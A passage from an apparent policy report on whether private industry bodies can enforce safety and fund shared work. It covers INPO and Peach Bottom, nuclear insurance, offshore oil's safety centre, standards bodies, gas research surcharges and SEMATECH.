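The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing its report and discussing it with INPO's president. It watches how operators perform in a simulator and, where possible, during real start-ups and shutdowns. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to start ticking boxes.

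The utility's top executives hear the results at an exit meeting, and the plant writes back to explain how it will fix each problem. INPO posts lessons useful to other plants on a private website, without naming the plant. If the plant did badly, INPO watches it more closely and arranges help from other companies.

Each site also gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. When the Oil Spill Commission reported, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

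Once a year, usually in November, INPO's president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and shows them the grades for every site. Any chief executive responsible for a site with a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO names only the plants with a 1, the top grade, and a former chief nuclear officer compared this honour to winning an Academy Award. Embarrassing a colleague is almost no burden on the other chief executives, so this punishment largely avoids the second-order free-riding seen in the laboratory experiments. Some chief executives also lend their own staff to a badly run plant.

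### What happened at Peach Bottom?

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, showed what INPO could do when a utility would not listen. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. The company forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, with a covering letter from a company executive, Austin (1988).

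In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that performance at the Peach Bottom plant was declining and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. The managers were so defensive at the exit meeting in January 1986 that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. In April, Pate went to Philadelphia to see him privately, and INPO sent a small team to check on progress. By then INPO had listed 431 shortfalls at the plant, 141 of which involved how staff did their jobs, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO evaluated the plant again in October 1986 and raised its grade only to 4.

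The government had no more success. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of mistakes by licensed operators, and its chairman met the chief executive in November to express his concern.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. The information came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They had first complained to managers, without result. In later interviews, witnesses described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

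The company then asked INPO to set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on its recovery, but sent its plan to the NRC without giving the panel a proper chance to review it. In August 1987, Pate told a committee of the board that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not fundamentally changed and that any improvements probably wouldn't last. INPO evaluated the plant again in September and gave it another 5. When INPO's team presented more criticisms in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised.

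Pate's letter in January 1988 went further, pointing out that the company had removed shift supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs while nobody at head office appeared to have faced any consequences. INPO asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. By the end of the month, the company had accepted responsibility and hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The NRC's staff also recommended punishing the company and the operators themselves (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*).

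Pate's chronology attributes the NRC's order to close Peach Bottom to reports of sleeping operators, so it doesn't support the Oil Spill Commission's claim that INPO's concerns prompted the order. The plant also kept running for more than a year after its first grade of 5, which the commission says triggers a shutdown, until the government stopped it. By then, INPO had used nearly every form of private pressure available to it for over two years, with little effect.

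But the NRC's warnings and its fine hadn't worked either. The closure made the difference, probably because a utility loses money every day that a plant is idle, which gives its directors a reason to find out what went wrong. The NRC was still assessing the restart plan in October 1988, some 19 months after the closure. With the plant closed, INPO could tell the directors, with the authority of people who ran reactors themselves, that their own senior managers were the problem. INPO did influence the board, but it did so after the government had closed the plant, which INPO had no power to do.

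### What would a utility lose by leaving?

A utility can resign from INPO and keep its licence, but it would lose the confidence of the NRC, which relies heavily on INPO. The two organisations meet formally four times a year, and INPO notifies the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO, which reviews and accredits them every two years. If a utility left, the NRC would have to find another way to check that the utility's training was adequate.

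The insurer's leverage is more direct. Utilities insure their plants against damage, decontamination costs and lost production through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its policyholders. NEIL is allowed to look at INPO's grades, though it doesn't get copies, and it charges highly rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility has ever tried to leave. If one did, NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling its cover, according to the Oil Spill Commission.

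This amounts to coercive backing, but it may not come from an outsider, since utilities own both the safety body and the insurer. In effect, they punish one another through their insurance company. This sanction is much stronger than expulsion from a trade association, but it works only because a reactor is very hard to run without insurance.

Federal law also makes the utilities financially dependent on one another. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry liability insurance, limits how much they can owe after an accident, and provides government support for losses beyond what the insurance covers (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Later amendments added retrospective premiums, which operators pay only after an accident. Suppose an accident does $2 billion more damage than the plant's own policy covers, and there are 100 reactors. The owners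 would owe $20 million per reactor, up to a legal maximum, even if their own plants were perfectly safe.

Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this "suicide pact" led to INPO because the utilities only realised after Three Mile Island that they were insuring one another. The pact probably contributed, but it was already in force before the accident, when the utilities were still acting in isolation. Sharing the bill for an accident makes a safety body more valuable to every utility, but it doesn't stop any of them from free-riding. The legal limit on liability also gives a careless operator less to fear. NEIL's rule does more to prevent free-riding because it penalises the utility that leaves INPO.

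### Are the plants safer because of INPO?

American plants have become more reliable since the 1980s. They have far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the Oil Spill Commission reports that what it calls collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their earlier level. Camacho describes a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

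The industry often cites its public safety record. An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2009) that radiation from US commercial plants had not injured any member of the public in more than 50 years. That period includes the Three Mile Island accident and two decades before INPO existed, so the record can't show that INPO made a difference.

The lack of another meltdown is better evidence that the plants became safer. Trout describes a 1981 study that used insurance premiums to work out how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core. The study put it at about once in every 400 years of running one reactor, while an official estimate from 1975 was once in 20,000. A fleet of 100 reactors running for 40 years would have an average of ten such accidents at the insurers' rate and 0.2 at the official one. Without any safety improvement, the fleet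 would have about an 82 percent chance of avoiding an accident at the official rate, but almost no chance at the insurers' rate. According to Trout, a 1992 review of past accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

INPO's share of the credit is much harder to establish. Every utility joined, so nobody can compare members with similar non-members, as King and Lenox did in the chemical industry. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and insurers were inspecting plants. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff and mentions NEIL and two other industry organisations alongside INPO.

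American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the liability cover, adds a surcharge to a plant's premium if the insurer's inspectors find problems. Trout reports that their ratings tend to agree with the NRC's reports and a private INPO safety index. This agreement among three sets of inspectors suggests that INPO's assessments measure something real, but it does not show that being assessed made any plant safer.

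### Peer pressure or the regulator?

Rees attributes INPO's success mainly to shared norms. In his account, the utilities came to see themselves as a community with common standards, and their executives cared about how they looked to one another. The annual meeting of chief executives fits this account well, as does the prestige of a rating of 1. Utilities pursue a 1 even though the NRC would let them operate with a 2, but lower insurance premiums are presumably part of the reason.

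The safety body operates under a regulator that can shut any plant in the country. Peach Bottom is the strongest evidence that this power matters, because one order from the NRC achieved more there than two years of disapproval from peers. But the government could already close plants before 1979, and the utilities still did little together, so the regulator's power alone probably doesn't explain their later cooperation. Three Mile Island seems to have changed what the utilities believed about one another. Once they saw that an accident at another company's plant could stop them all from building reactors, they had a reason to want a safety body, and the regulator and insurer gave each of them a reason not to leave the work to others.

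New companies offer a further test of whether peer pressure is enough, because they have no history with the established utilities. In April 2026, nine companies were taking part in a Department of Energy pilot programme for new kinds of reactor, and Camacho found that only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors, which suggests that peer pressure is not enough. However, many of the newcomers are years away from producing electricity and have little for INPO to inspect. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first developer of advanced reactors to join INPO itself, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

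The NRC is planning to inspect power plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and he describes INPO's inspections as far more intrusive than the NRC's. But the change could weaken INPO, which he wants to rely on. If utilities comply with INPO partly because they fear closure, less scrutiny from the NRC may reduce INPO's influence over a utility like Philadelphia Electric.

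INPO's secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge any of this. Only chief executives and site managers receive the grades, and even the insurer can't keep a copy. People who lived near Peach Bottom in 1986 could not have known that INPO had put the plant in its lowest category. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour or scepticism. It has also asked whether a body that depends on the industry's money can be impartial.

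Defenders of INPO's secrecy usually argue that staff will admit mistakes more readily if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. That is plausible, and secrecy also lets INPO threaten disclosure. Pate's most forceful step was to ask that the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator see his letter. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether an inspection was candid or lax.

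### The same methods across borders

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. It now has more than 120 members, which run over 430 reactors, and it sends teams of peers to inspect plants. But its members answer to many governments, and no single regulator or insurer backs it everywhere.

Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) when a tsunami flooded the plant in 2011 and three of its reactors melted down. At the time, WANO aimed to review each plant about once every six years and looked mainly at how staff operated it. The disaster resulted largely from the plant's design, since the sea wall was too low and the flood knocked out the emergency power. Afterwards, WANO's members agreed to reviews every four years, with follow-up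 visits in between, and extended the reviews to cover aspects of plant design.

WANO's members evidently could have accepted more scrutiny before 2011, as chemical companies could have before 2002. WANO's reforms took a catastrophe to bring about, but they show that a safety body can become stricter without a single powerful regulator.

### Why did offshore oil not get an INPO?

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 men and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Oil Spill Commission recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute like INPO, with strict audits and support from chief executives. It insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group.

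API also wrote safety standards, many of which the government had adopted as regulations. Industry officials told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator," meaning what almost every operator could already manage. For years API had also opposed a rule that would have made every company adopt a full safety management system. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported that API rejected the commission's criticism of the industry and said it was developing its own safety programme for deepwater drilling.

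In 2011 API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation, against the commission's advice. Companies join voluntarily and agree to outside audits of their safety management systems. The centre accredits auditors, collects incident reports and publishes combined results. Unlike INPO, it doesn't rank companies in front of their rivals' chief executives. A company that leaves can keep drilling. Federal rules now require offshore operators to have their systems audited whether or not they belong to the centre.

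The centre has therefore survived, but there is little evidence about what it has achieved. Its figures come from members' own reports and do not show whether members have fewer accidents than similar companies that haven't joined. Years without a major spill would not show whether the centre has improved safety either, because the Gulf had none from 1979 to 2010, when no such centre existed.

After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, oil companies promised to pay for more research into cleaning up oil, partly through a new body called the Marine Spill Response Corporation. According to the Oil Spill Commission, the companies soon forgot this promise, and the corporation became underfunded and failed to innovate. By contrast, in 2010 four of the largest companies quickly promised $1 billion for equipment to contain a leaking deepwater well. This equipment is a club good, because other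 companies can use it only by joining the group or buying a service contract.

The two industries differ in several ways that might explain why one got a strict body and the other didn't.

| Condition | US nuclear power | Offshore oil in the Gulf of Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Direct competition | Mostly local monopolies when INPO began | Companies compete for drilling rights and contracts |
| Number and variety of firms | 26 utilities in 2010, with fixed sites and a few reactor designs | Global oil companies, small independents and many contractors, working in changing locations |
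| Trade secrets | Similar technology, so visitors learn little that a rival could use | Companies worry that inspectors from rivals will see their methods |
| Insurance | A shared insurer sees the grades and expects membership | The largest companies can insure themselves |
| Permission to operate | A federal licence, from an agency that relies on INPO | A federal lease, which does not depend on joining the centre |

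Competition may matter less than it seems. Many American reactors have sold their electricity in competitive wholesale markets since the 1990s, yet INPO has kept all its members. The utilities also weren't a close community to begin with. Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle in the oil industry, because a visiting team has to see how a company drills to assess it. Oil executives also feared that working together on safety would expose them to antitrust claims.

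The role of government is probably more important. From 2004 to 2009, offshore oil and gas workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both places, so differences between companies are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The commission attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation. It also pointed out that the US government manages the offshore oilfields on the public's behalf and could require any company that wants to drill there to join a safety institute. Even an oil company large enough to do without an insurer would then have had much the same reason to stay in the institute as a utility has to stay in INPO.

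## What happens to standards bodies and research consortia when outside money stops?

A research consortium can survive the loss of outside money, but it is likely to spend less and to concentrate on the firms that still pay. That is roughly what happened to SEMATECH and the Gas Research Institute, two large American consortia. SEMATECH received its last federal grant in 1996, and the Gas Research Institute's funding from a charge on gas shipments ended in 2004. Neither was a safety body, and nor are most of the other organisations discussed here, so we can't learn from them whether rivals will obey costly rules or punish one another. But like safety bodies, they had to pay for something that other companies could use for free, and the dates and amounts of their outside funding are known.

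### How do standards bodies pay their way?

The International Organization for Standardization sells its standards and collects subscriptions from the national standards bodies that belong to it. ASTM International, an American body that covers products from steel to toys, also relies heavily on sales. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for web pages, gives its documents away and charges members dues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet, has no paying members. It charges people to attend its meetings and gets the rest of its funding from sponsors, an endowment and the Internet Society, a non-profit.

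A standards body that sells its documents can exclude anyone who doesn't pay, but a standard is more useful when everyone can read it. The pressure to give it away grows once a government writes it into law, because people expect to read the law for free. Membership dues avoid this conflict, but companies can then once again use the standard without joining.

Companies seem willing to take part in standards bodies. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) cites one list of 298 standards organisations in information and communications technology alone, and another of more than 400. Much of the cost never appears in these bodies' accounts, because companies pay their own engineers to write and debate proposals.

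### Why do compatibility standards need so little enforcement?

A company that makes phone chargers with a nonstandard plug will soon lose customers, so it has good reason to follow the common design even if nobody inspects its factory. Simcoe therefore calls compatibility standards "self-enforcing". The more people use a standard, the more a company loses by ignoring it, so standards bodies can be very influential without any power to punish.

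Safety standards usually lack this advantage. A charger with thin insulation fits the socket just as well as a safe one and costs less to make. Most buyers can't see the difference, and a fire may harm people other than the buyer. Safety standards therefore need testing organisations, such as Underwriters Laboratories, to check products.

The contrast has exceptions, because a product can work with others and still cause trouble for them. Computers on a crowded network, for instance, are supposed to slow down to let other traffic through, and one that doesn't may get its own data through faster. The IETF has published a catalogue of the harm companies cause when they don't follow one of its protocols. But for most compatibility standards, agreeing on the standard is harder than getting companies to follow it.

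### How commercial interests slowed the IETF

Academics and government researchers dominated the early IETF. As the internet became a business, the share of participants from private organisations rose from roughly 50 percent in 1993 to over 80 percent by 2001. Companies now had products that depended on which standards the IETF chose. Microsoft and AOL, for example, both sent proposals to a committee on instant messaging while they were competing for that market.

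Simcoe studied 2,601 proposals submitted to IETF committees between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Those that became standards took 774 days on average. He measured commercial interest by using email addresses to estimate the share of each committee's participants who came from private organisations.

Commercially important technology may also be more complicated, so simply comparing committees could mislead. As a control, Simcoe used the technical information and experimental ideas that IETF committees publish without endorsing. These documents go through the same review as standards, but companies have much less reason to block them because nobody has to follow them. If complexity caused the delays, it should have slowed these documents as well as standards.

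He found that each extra percentage point of private participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to agree on a standard, beyond any effect on the unendorsed documents. Private participation in the committees grew by 30 percentage points during the 1990s, which implies about eight months of extra delay for a typical standard.

One weakness is that authors who met strong opposition might have given up on endorsement and published their proposal as an experiment instead. Simcoe tried to allow for this by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft, since they suggest that its authors wanted a standard. He acknowledges that this wouldn't work if drafts with more of these words were also harder to agree on for other reasons.

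He attributes the delay to companies holding out for their own designs when they can't compensate one another cheaply. Suppose that two firms would each gain 10 from a common standard, and the firm whose design wins would gain another 6. If they don't settle today, the next meeting is equally likely to choose either design, and waiting costs each firm 1. Waiting is therefore worth 10 + 3 − 1, or 12, to each firm on average.

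If one firm could pay the other 2 to accept its design, the winner would get 14 and the loser 12, so they would settle at once. But standards bodies often restrict cash payments, partly for fear of antitrust lawsuits, and firms offer technical compromises or cheap patent licences instead. If a compromise lowers the winner's payoff by 5 and raises the loser's by only 2, the winner would get 11, and both firms would rather wait.

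Delay can be useful, since designs may improve while the committee argues. But a well-funded safety body could still fail to agree on rules, especially if a rule favoured one company's technology. Safety rules would then be harder to establish and enforce than compatibility standards.

### Who paid for software security after Heartbleed?

Software can follow a common standard even if nobody has paid for the work to be done safely. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL worked well with other software, but a programming mistake let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, yet the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from consulting.

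Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software, persuaded Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others to pay for the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which funded OpenSSL and similar projects. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also funded by companies, replaced it in 2020.

No government made these companies pay. Their behaviour fits Olson's view that a good may get funded if a few large users gain enough from it, but they were already large users before 2014 and acted only after a serious failure, much as the nuclear utilities did. They were also paying to repair software they used themselves, and the cost was tiny for companies of their size, so their response is weaker evidence that they would fund a body with the power to delay their own products.

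### Why would firms ask for a compulsory levy?

A 1966 law charged American cotton growers for research and advertising for all cotton, but any grower who objected could claim a refund and still benefit from the advertising. In 1990, Congress provided for an end to refunds, and growers and importers approved the change in a vote the following year.

Growers in a prisoner's dilemma could sensibly claim a levy refund every year and still vote to abolish refunds, because abolishing them would make everyone else pay too. But the same reform extended the levy to imported cotton, so some growers may have voted for it mainly to make foreign competitors pay.

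Compulsory funding can also protect a body from pressure by its funders. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organisation that writes American accounting rules, used to depend on sales of its publications and on contributions from accounting firms and companies. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee on public companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, mainly to make the board more independent. A company that pays voluntarily can threaten to stop if it dislikes a rule, and even an unfulfilled threat may give it influence.

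The board's compulsory funding has continued, so its history doesn't show what happens when a subsidy ends. American securities law also requires public companies to follow the board's rules, so they can't escape them by withholding money. A safety body with compulsory funding but voluntary rules would still have to persuade firms to comply.

### The gas institute that pipelines could join for free

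The Gas Research Institute (GRI) is a better test because its compulsory income was large and then disappeared on a fixed schedule. During the gas shortages of the 1970s, the federal regulator wanted the industry to do more research together. In 1976 the industry set up GRI as a non-profit that planned research on subjects ranging from gas production to household appliances, and hired laboratories and universities to carry it out.

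Pipeline companies joined the Gas Research Institute (GRI) voluntarily. Each member added a small surcharge to the gas it carried across state lines and passed the money to GRI. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved GRI's budget and the surcharge every year. FERC also set the price of the gas, so customers paid the surcharge on top of that price. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) describes the pipelines as conduits for their customers' money. *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research* (Crow, 1992) puts GRI's 1992 budget at $200 million.

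Competition disrupted this arrangement from the late 1980s, when customers began to demand discounts. Suppose the regulated price is 30 and the surcharge is 1.5. At full price, a customer pays 31.5 and the pipeline keeps 30. If a rival's offer forces the total down to 28, the pipeline still owes GRI 1.5 and keeps only 26.5, so research that used to cost it nothing now reduces its profit.

Two members, ANR Pipeline and United Gas Pipeline, resigned from the Gas Research Institute (GRI) effective at the start of 1993, and many others threatened to follow. ANR praised GRI's research but said competition had forced it to cut its prices. Some pipelines also doubted that GRI was spending its money efficiently. Crow thought some might resent GRI's growing interest in gas production research, which was more useful to other parts of the industry.

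FERC kept the remaining members by letting them take discounts out of the surcharge first. In the example, a pipeline that charged 28 would now owe GRI nothing, and one that charged 31 would owe 1. GRI expected to lose $43 million in 1993 as a result and made up for it with a new charge on customers who paid for guaranteed service. State agencies sued on behalf of households, arguing that customers who couldn't negotiate a discount would now pay more than their share. They also doubted that many pipelines would leave. The D.C. Circuit upheld the change in *Public Utilities Commission of the State of California v. FERC* (1994), largely because two pipelines had already left.

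Those two pipelines resigned while the surcharge was still legally available, so the loss of a subsidy can't explain their departure. Price competition was the more direct cause, because it made them bear a cost they had previously passed on. The long membership list of the 1980s was therefore poor evidence that pipelines would pay for research themselves.

### Did voluntary money replace the surcharge?

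In March 1997 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) held a conference on how to fund the Gas Research Institute (GRI). William Hogan, a professor who sat on GRI's board, warned that voluntary funding would invite free-riding. FERC responded by proposing a permanent surcharge, with no discounts, on all the gas that interstate pipelines carried. The surcharge would have paid for a core programme of research with widely shared benefits, and companies would have funded the rest voluntarily.

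This met too much opposition to succeed, and in 1998 the industry and its customers agreed instead to phase out the surcharge by the end of 2004. The table combines the earlier budgets reported by Crow and in FERC's *Gas Research Institute; Notice of Annual Application* (1997) with the schedule in Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998).

| Year | GRI's budget, or its industry funding under the 1998 agreement ($ million) |
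|---|---|
| 1992 | 200 |
| 1997 | 170 |
| 1998 | 164 |
| 1999 | 132 |
| 2000 | 98 |
| 2001 | up to 70 |
| 2002–2004 | 60 a year |
| From 2005 | No compulsory surcharge |

GRI combined with an older research organisation in 2000 to form the Gas Technology Institute (GTI). The following year, its president said GTI would start running many parts of the business as if the surcharge had already ended. But in 2004 GTI asked FERC to approve a new surcharge that would raise $48 million a year for five years.

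*GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004) reports that the American Gas Association estimated this would cost each household 67 cents a year. The Department of Transportation also supported it, warning that pipelines were ageing while the industry was spending less on research to keep them sound. Gas producers and large industrial users opposed it. Producers complained that GTI had neglected research on exploration and production, and both groups thought voluntary, private and federal money could be enough.

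FERC rejected the request in November 2004, mainly because GTI was bound by the agreement GRI had signed. FERC also noted in its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) that GTI was already getting about $42 million a year for research from other sources. That was about a fifth of GRI's 1992 budget, and less after adjusting for inflation, although the two organisations did not do identical work. Pipeline companies and related sources had promised only $2 million to $3 million a year, while GTI wanted to spend $11 million a year on gas transmission research.

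The commissioners added that if the research couldn't attract adequate support, forcing the industry and its customers to pay for it was unjustified. This doesn't follow if the benefits are widely shared, because low contributions could also reflect free-riding. GTI argued similarly that some technologies would benefit consumers broadly but would never repay a single company that developed them.

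It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from free-riding. Producers disagreed with GTI about what to study, and may have refused to pay for that reason. The surcharge may also have discouraged other funding arrangements. Any pipeline company could ask FERC to let it recover reasonable research costs through its prices. FERC had received no such applications, which it thought understandable while companies could still hope for a surcharge. If so, contributions in 2004 were probably lower than they would have been once everybody knew the compulsory money was gone.

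### What survived of gas research?

In 2003, with the surcharge about to end, gas utilities set up a members-only research group called Operations Technology Development. In 2021, its 28 members were paying a total of $12 million a year, according to *OTD Overview* (Adamo, 2021). GTI administers the group, whose projects cover safety as well as cheaper and more reliable operation.

The group's rules solve part of the free-rider problem. A member utility's dues depend on how many customer meters it has, so it can't save money by letting others pay for a project. But it can choose which projects its dues support, and it sees the results of all of them, so it could still spend its dues on its own problems and leave the common ones to others.

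These utilities can also pay more easily than the pipelines could, because most are local monopolies and some can recover research costs from their customers. Atmos Energy's *Atmos Responses to AG RFI Set 2 Volume 1* includes a 2011 letter in which the company told Kentucky's regulator that it paid for part of its participation with research funds covered by its state tariff. Atmos's voluntary membership therefore still relied partly on a regulated price, as pipelines' membership of GRI once had.

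The group is also small compared with what GTI had wanted. GTI's 2004 proposal included $19 million a year for research on local gas distribution. The group's $12 million in 2021 was less than half that amount after adjusting for inflation, though utilities could also pay for research in other ways.

GTI's own revenue rose from $72 million in 2015 to $124 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Institute Of Gas Technology*, which lists its tax filings under an older name. About half of the 2024 total came from services and 40 percent from contributions and grants. In January 2025 GTI announced nearly $250 million in federal awards for four projects on methane emissions, according to Pollution Online's *GTI Energy Secures DOE And EPA Funding To Advance Methane Monitoring* (2025). GTI kept going after the surcharge ended by finding other customers and another public sponsor, so its growth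 is not evidence that the gas industry took over paying for shared research.

### Why did SEMATECH give up its subsidy?

SEMATECH had a much easier transition. American chip makers set it up in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese rivals and the Defense Department feared depending on foreign chips. Its members, which accounted for about 75 percent of American chip makers' revenue, together contributed roughly $100 million a year, and the federal government matched it. In its final report to the Defense Department, SEMATECH (1997) reported totals of $848 million from the government and $863 million from members.

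SEMATECH worked on chip-manufacturing methods, which members could share while still competing on design. It directed about 60 percent of its resources to suppliers of chip-making equipment and materials. Those suppliers then sold improved machines to members and non-members on equal terms, so a chip maker could benefit without joining.

By 1992 American companies had overtaken their Japanese rivals in market share. The Defense Department proposed ending SEMATECH's dedicated funding that year, but SEMATECH's members wanted the money to continue, according to GAO's *Federal Research*. In 1994, however, its board voted to manage without federal money. SEMATECH then received $90 million a year from the government and employed about 800 people. It expected to scale back its operations and take on more of a coordinating role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sematech May Begin Phasing Out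 $90 Million in Federal Funding*. It received its last federal appropriation, of $50 million, in 1996.

*SEMATECH*, a short history by DARPA, the defence research agency that had administered the grant, says that the consortium was supporting itself by 1997. In 1998, SEMATECH created an international version of itself, which increased the number of potential contributors. One SEMATECH manager expected this to bring in more dues.

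SEMATECH's goals changed as its funding did. In 1987 its board wanted to give the whole American industry the means to lead the world in manufacturing. By February 1996 the stated aim was for members to create "shared competitive advantage". SEMATECH said it had never objected to outsiders benefiting from its work, but that as a wholly private organisation it had to emphasise what its members got for their money. The board had begun broadening its programme in 1993, so the loss of the subsidy does not explain every change. But the shift towards members' advantage is what Buchanan's theory of clubs would predict when members have to pay all the costs.

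The government's money also came with requests that members might not have made themselves. For three years a congressional committee recommended how much SEMATECH should spend on cleaner manufacturing. The figures were not legally binding, but SEMATECH exceeded them every year, at times spending more than twice as much. It also helped write common environmental, health and safety guidelines for equipment suppliers, the closest it came to a safety body's work. Members had their own reasons to want safer factories and less waste, so they might have paid for some of this anyway.

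SEMATECH survived the end of its subsidy, but it is harder to judge whether the subsidy worked. SEMATECH claimed that the government's $848 million had brought in more than $34.7 billion in taxes, but that figure is the tax its members paid, and they would have paid much of it without a consortium. GAO found it unclear how much credit SEMATECH deserved for the industry's recovery. The recovery helps explain why members could afford to keep funding it. They were also few and large, and they needed the same machines. GRI, by contrast, had to satisfy producers, pipelines, local utilities and factories, which wanted different research or none at all.

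American computer and chip companies founded another consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in 1982, partly in response to a Japanese programme of computer research. Members chose which projects to support and, almost from the start, paid for most of it. Its board voted to dissolve it in 2000. By then the Japanese programme had ended and the computer industry had changed a great deal, so the closure doesn't prove that members were free-riding.

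SEMATECH also returned to public funding. It later agreed to establish a research programme in Albany, New York. Over five years, the state would contribute $210 million and SEMATECH and its members $193 million, according to NY CREATES's *International SEMATECH announces it will establish its next generation 300 millimeter computer*. New York wanted the research done there and was willing to pay for it. Public money made up about 52 percent of the Albany programme's funding, compared with just under half of SEMATECH's funding during its first decade.

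## Does government backing keep a body alive and make it work?

Government can back a safety body by threatening to regulate the industry, or by delegating legal power through a law that makes firms join the body, pay it or follow its rules. The threat lapses when politicians lose interest, while the law stays in force until somebody repeals it. American electricity, stockbroking and hospitals each have a body with some legal backing. All three bodies have lasted for decades, but there is less evidence that they have made their industries safer.

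### How much will firms do to avoid a law?

In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model of companies that cut pollution voluntarily to prevent a law. Suppose a pollution law would be worth 50 to residents, but campaigning for it would cost them 20. If firms voluntarily make improvements worth 30, the law would add only 20, so residents have no reason to campaign and firms have no reason to do more. Residents end up no worse off than if they had campaigned and won, and firms avoid a stricter law. If campaigning cost residents only 10, firms would have to make improvements worth 40.

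Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this with US data on toxic emissions, using membership of conservation groups to measure how easily residents could organise. Emissions fell faster where membership was higher, as the model predicts. But places with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors or greener managers, so fear of new laws may not explain the whole difference.

Lyon and Maxwell later argued in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that companies profit from environmental efforts mainly by influencing regulation, and only modestly from cost savings and green marketing. This helps explain why an industry might want to act, but not which of its firms will pay.

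### Who does the work when the whole industry is threatened?

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) starts with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. Cutting emissions by x units costs a firm x². The government wants total emissions of 16 and will impose a tax of 4 per unit if the firms don't meet that target themselves. Under the tax, each firm would cut 2 units at a cost of 4, pay 32 in tax, and keep 64.

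| Profits of A and B | B takes part | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A takes part | 96 and 96 | 84 and 100 |
| A does not | 100 and 84 | 64 and 64 |

If B refuses, A still does better by making the entire cut of 4 units, which leaves it with 84 instead of 64. If A takes part, B does better by refusing. One firm therefore makes the whole cut and the other contributes nothing. The government gets its 16 units, but the cut costs 16 instead of the 8 it would cost if the firms shared it.

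A stricter target makes the outcome less certain. If the government wants total emissions of 12, a firm acting alone has to cut 8 units and keeps 36, the same as it would keep under the higher tax needed to reach that target. Both firms may then do nothing and accept the tax.

The same reasoning applies to larger industries. Suppose ten such firms must cut total emissions from 100 to 80 or face the tax of 4 per unit. If four firms share the work, each cuts 5 units and keeps a payoff of 75. If only three did, each would keep about 56, so they would rather accept the tax. A body of four is therefore stable, with six firms free-riding, because any member that left would bring on the tax and a fifth firm would lose 16 by joining.

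This assumes that the tax is certain to follow if the firms fail. If they doubt that the tax will come, they have less to lose by doing nothing.

| Chance of the tax if firms do nothing | Each firm's expected loss from doing nothing | Smallest group willing to act | Cost to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 36 | 4 firms | 25 |
| One in two | 18 | 5 firms | 16 |
| One in four | 9 | 7 firms | 8.2 |
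| One in ten | 3.6 | None | – |

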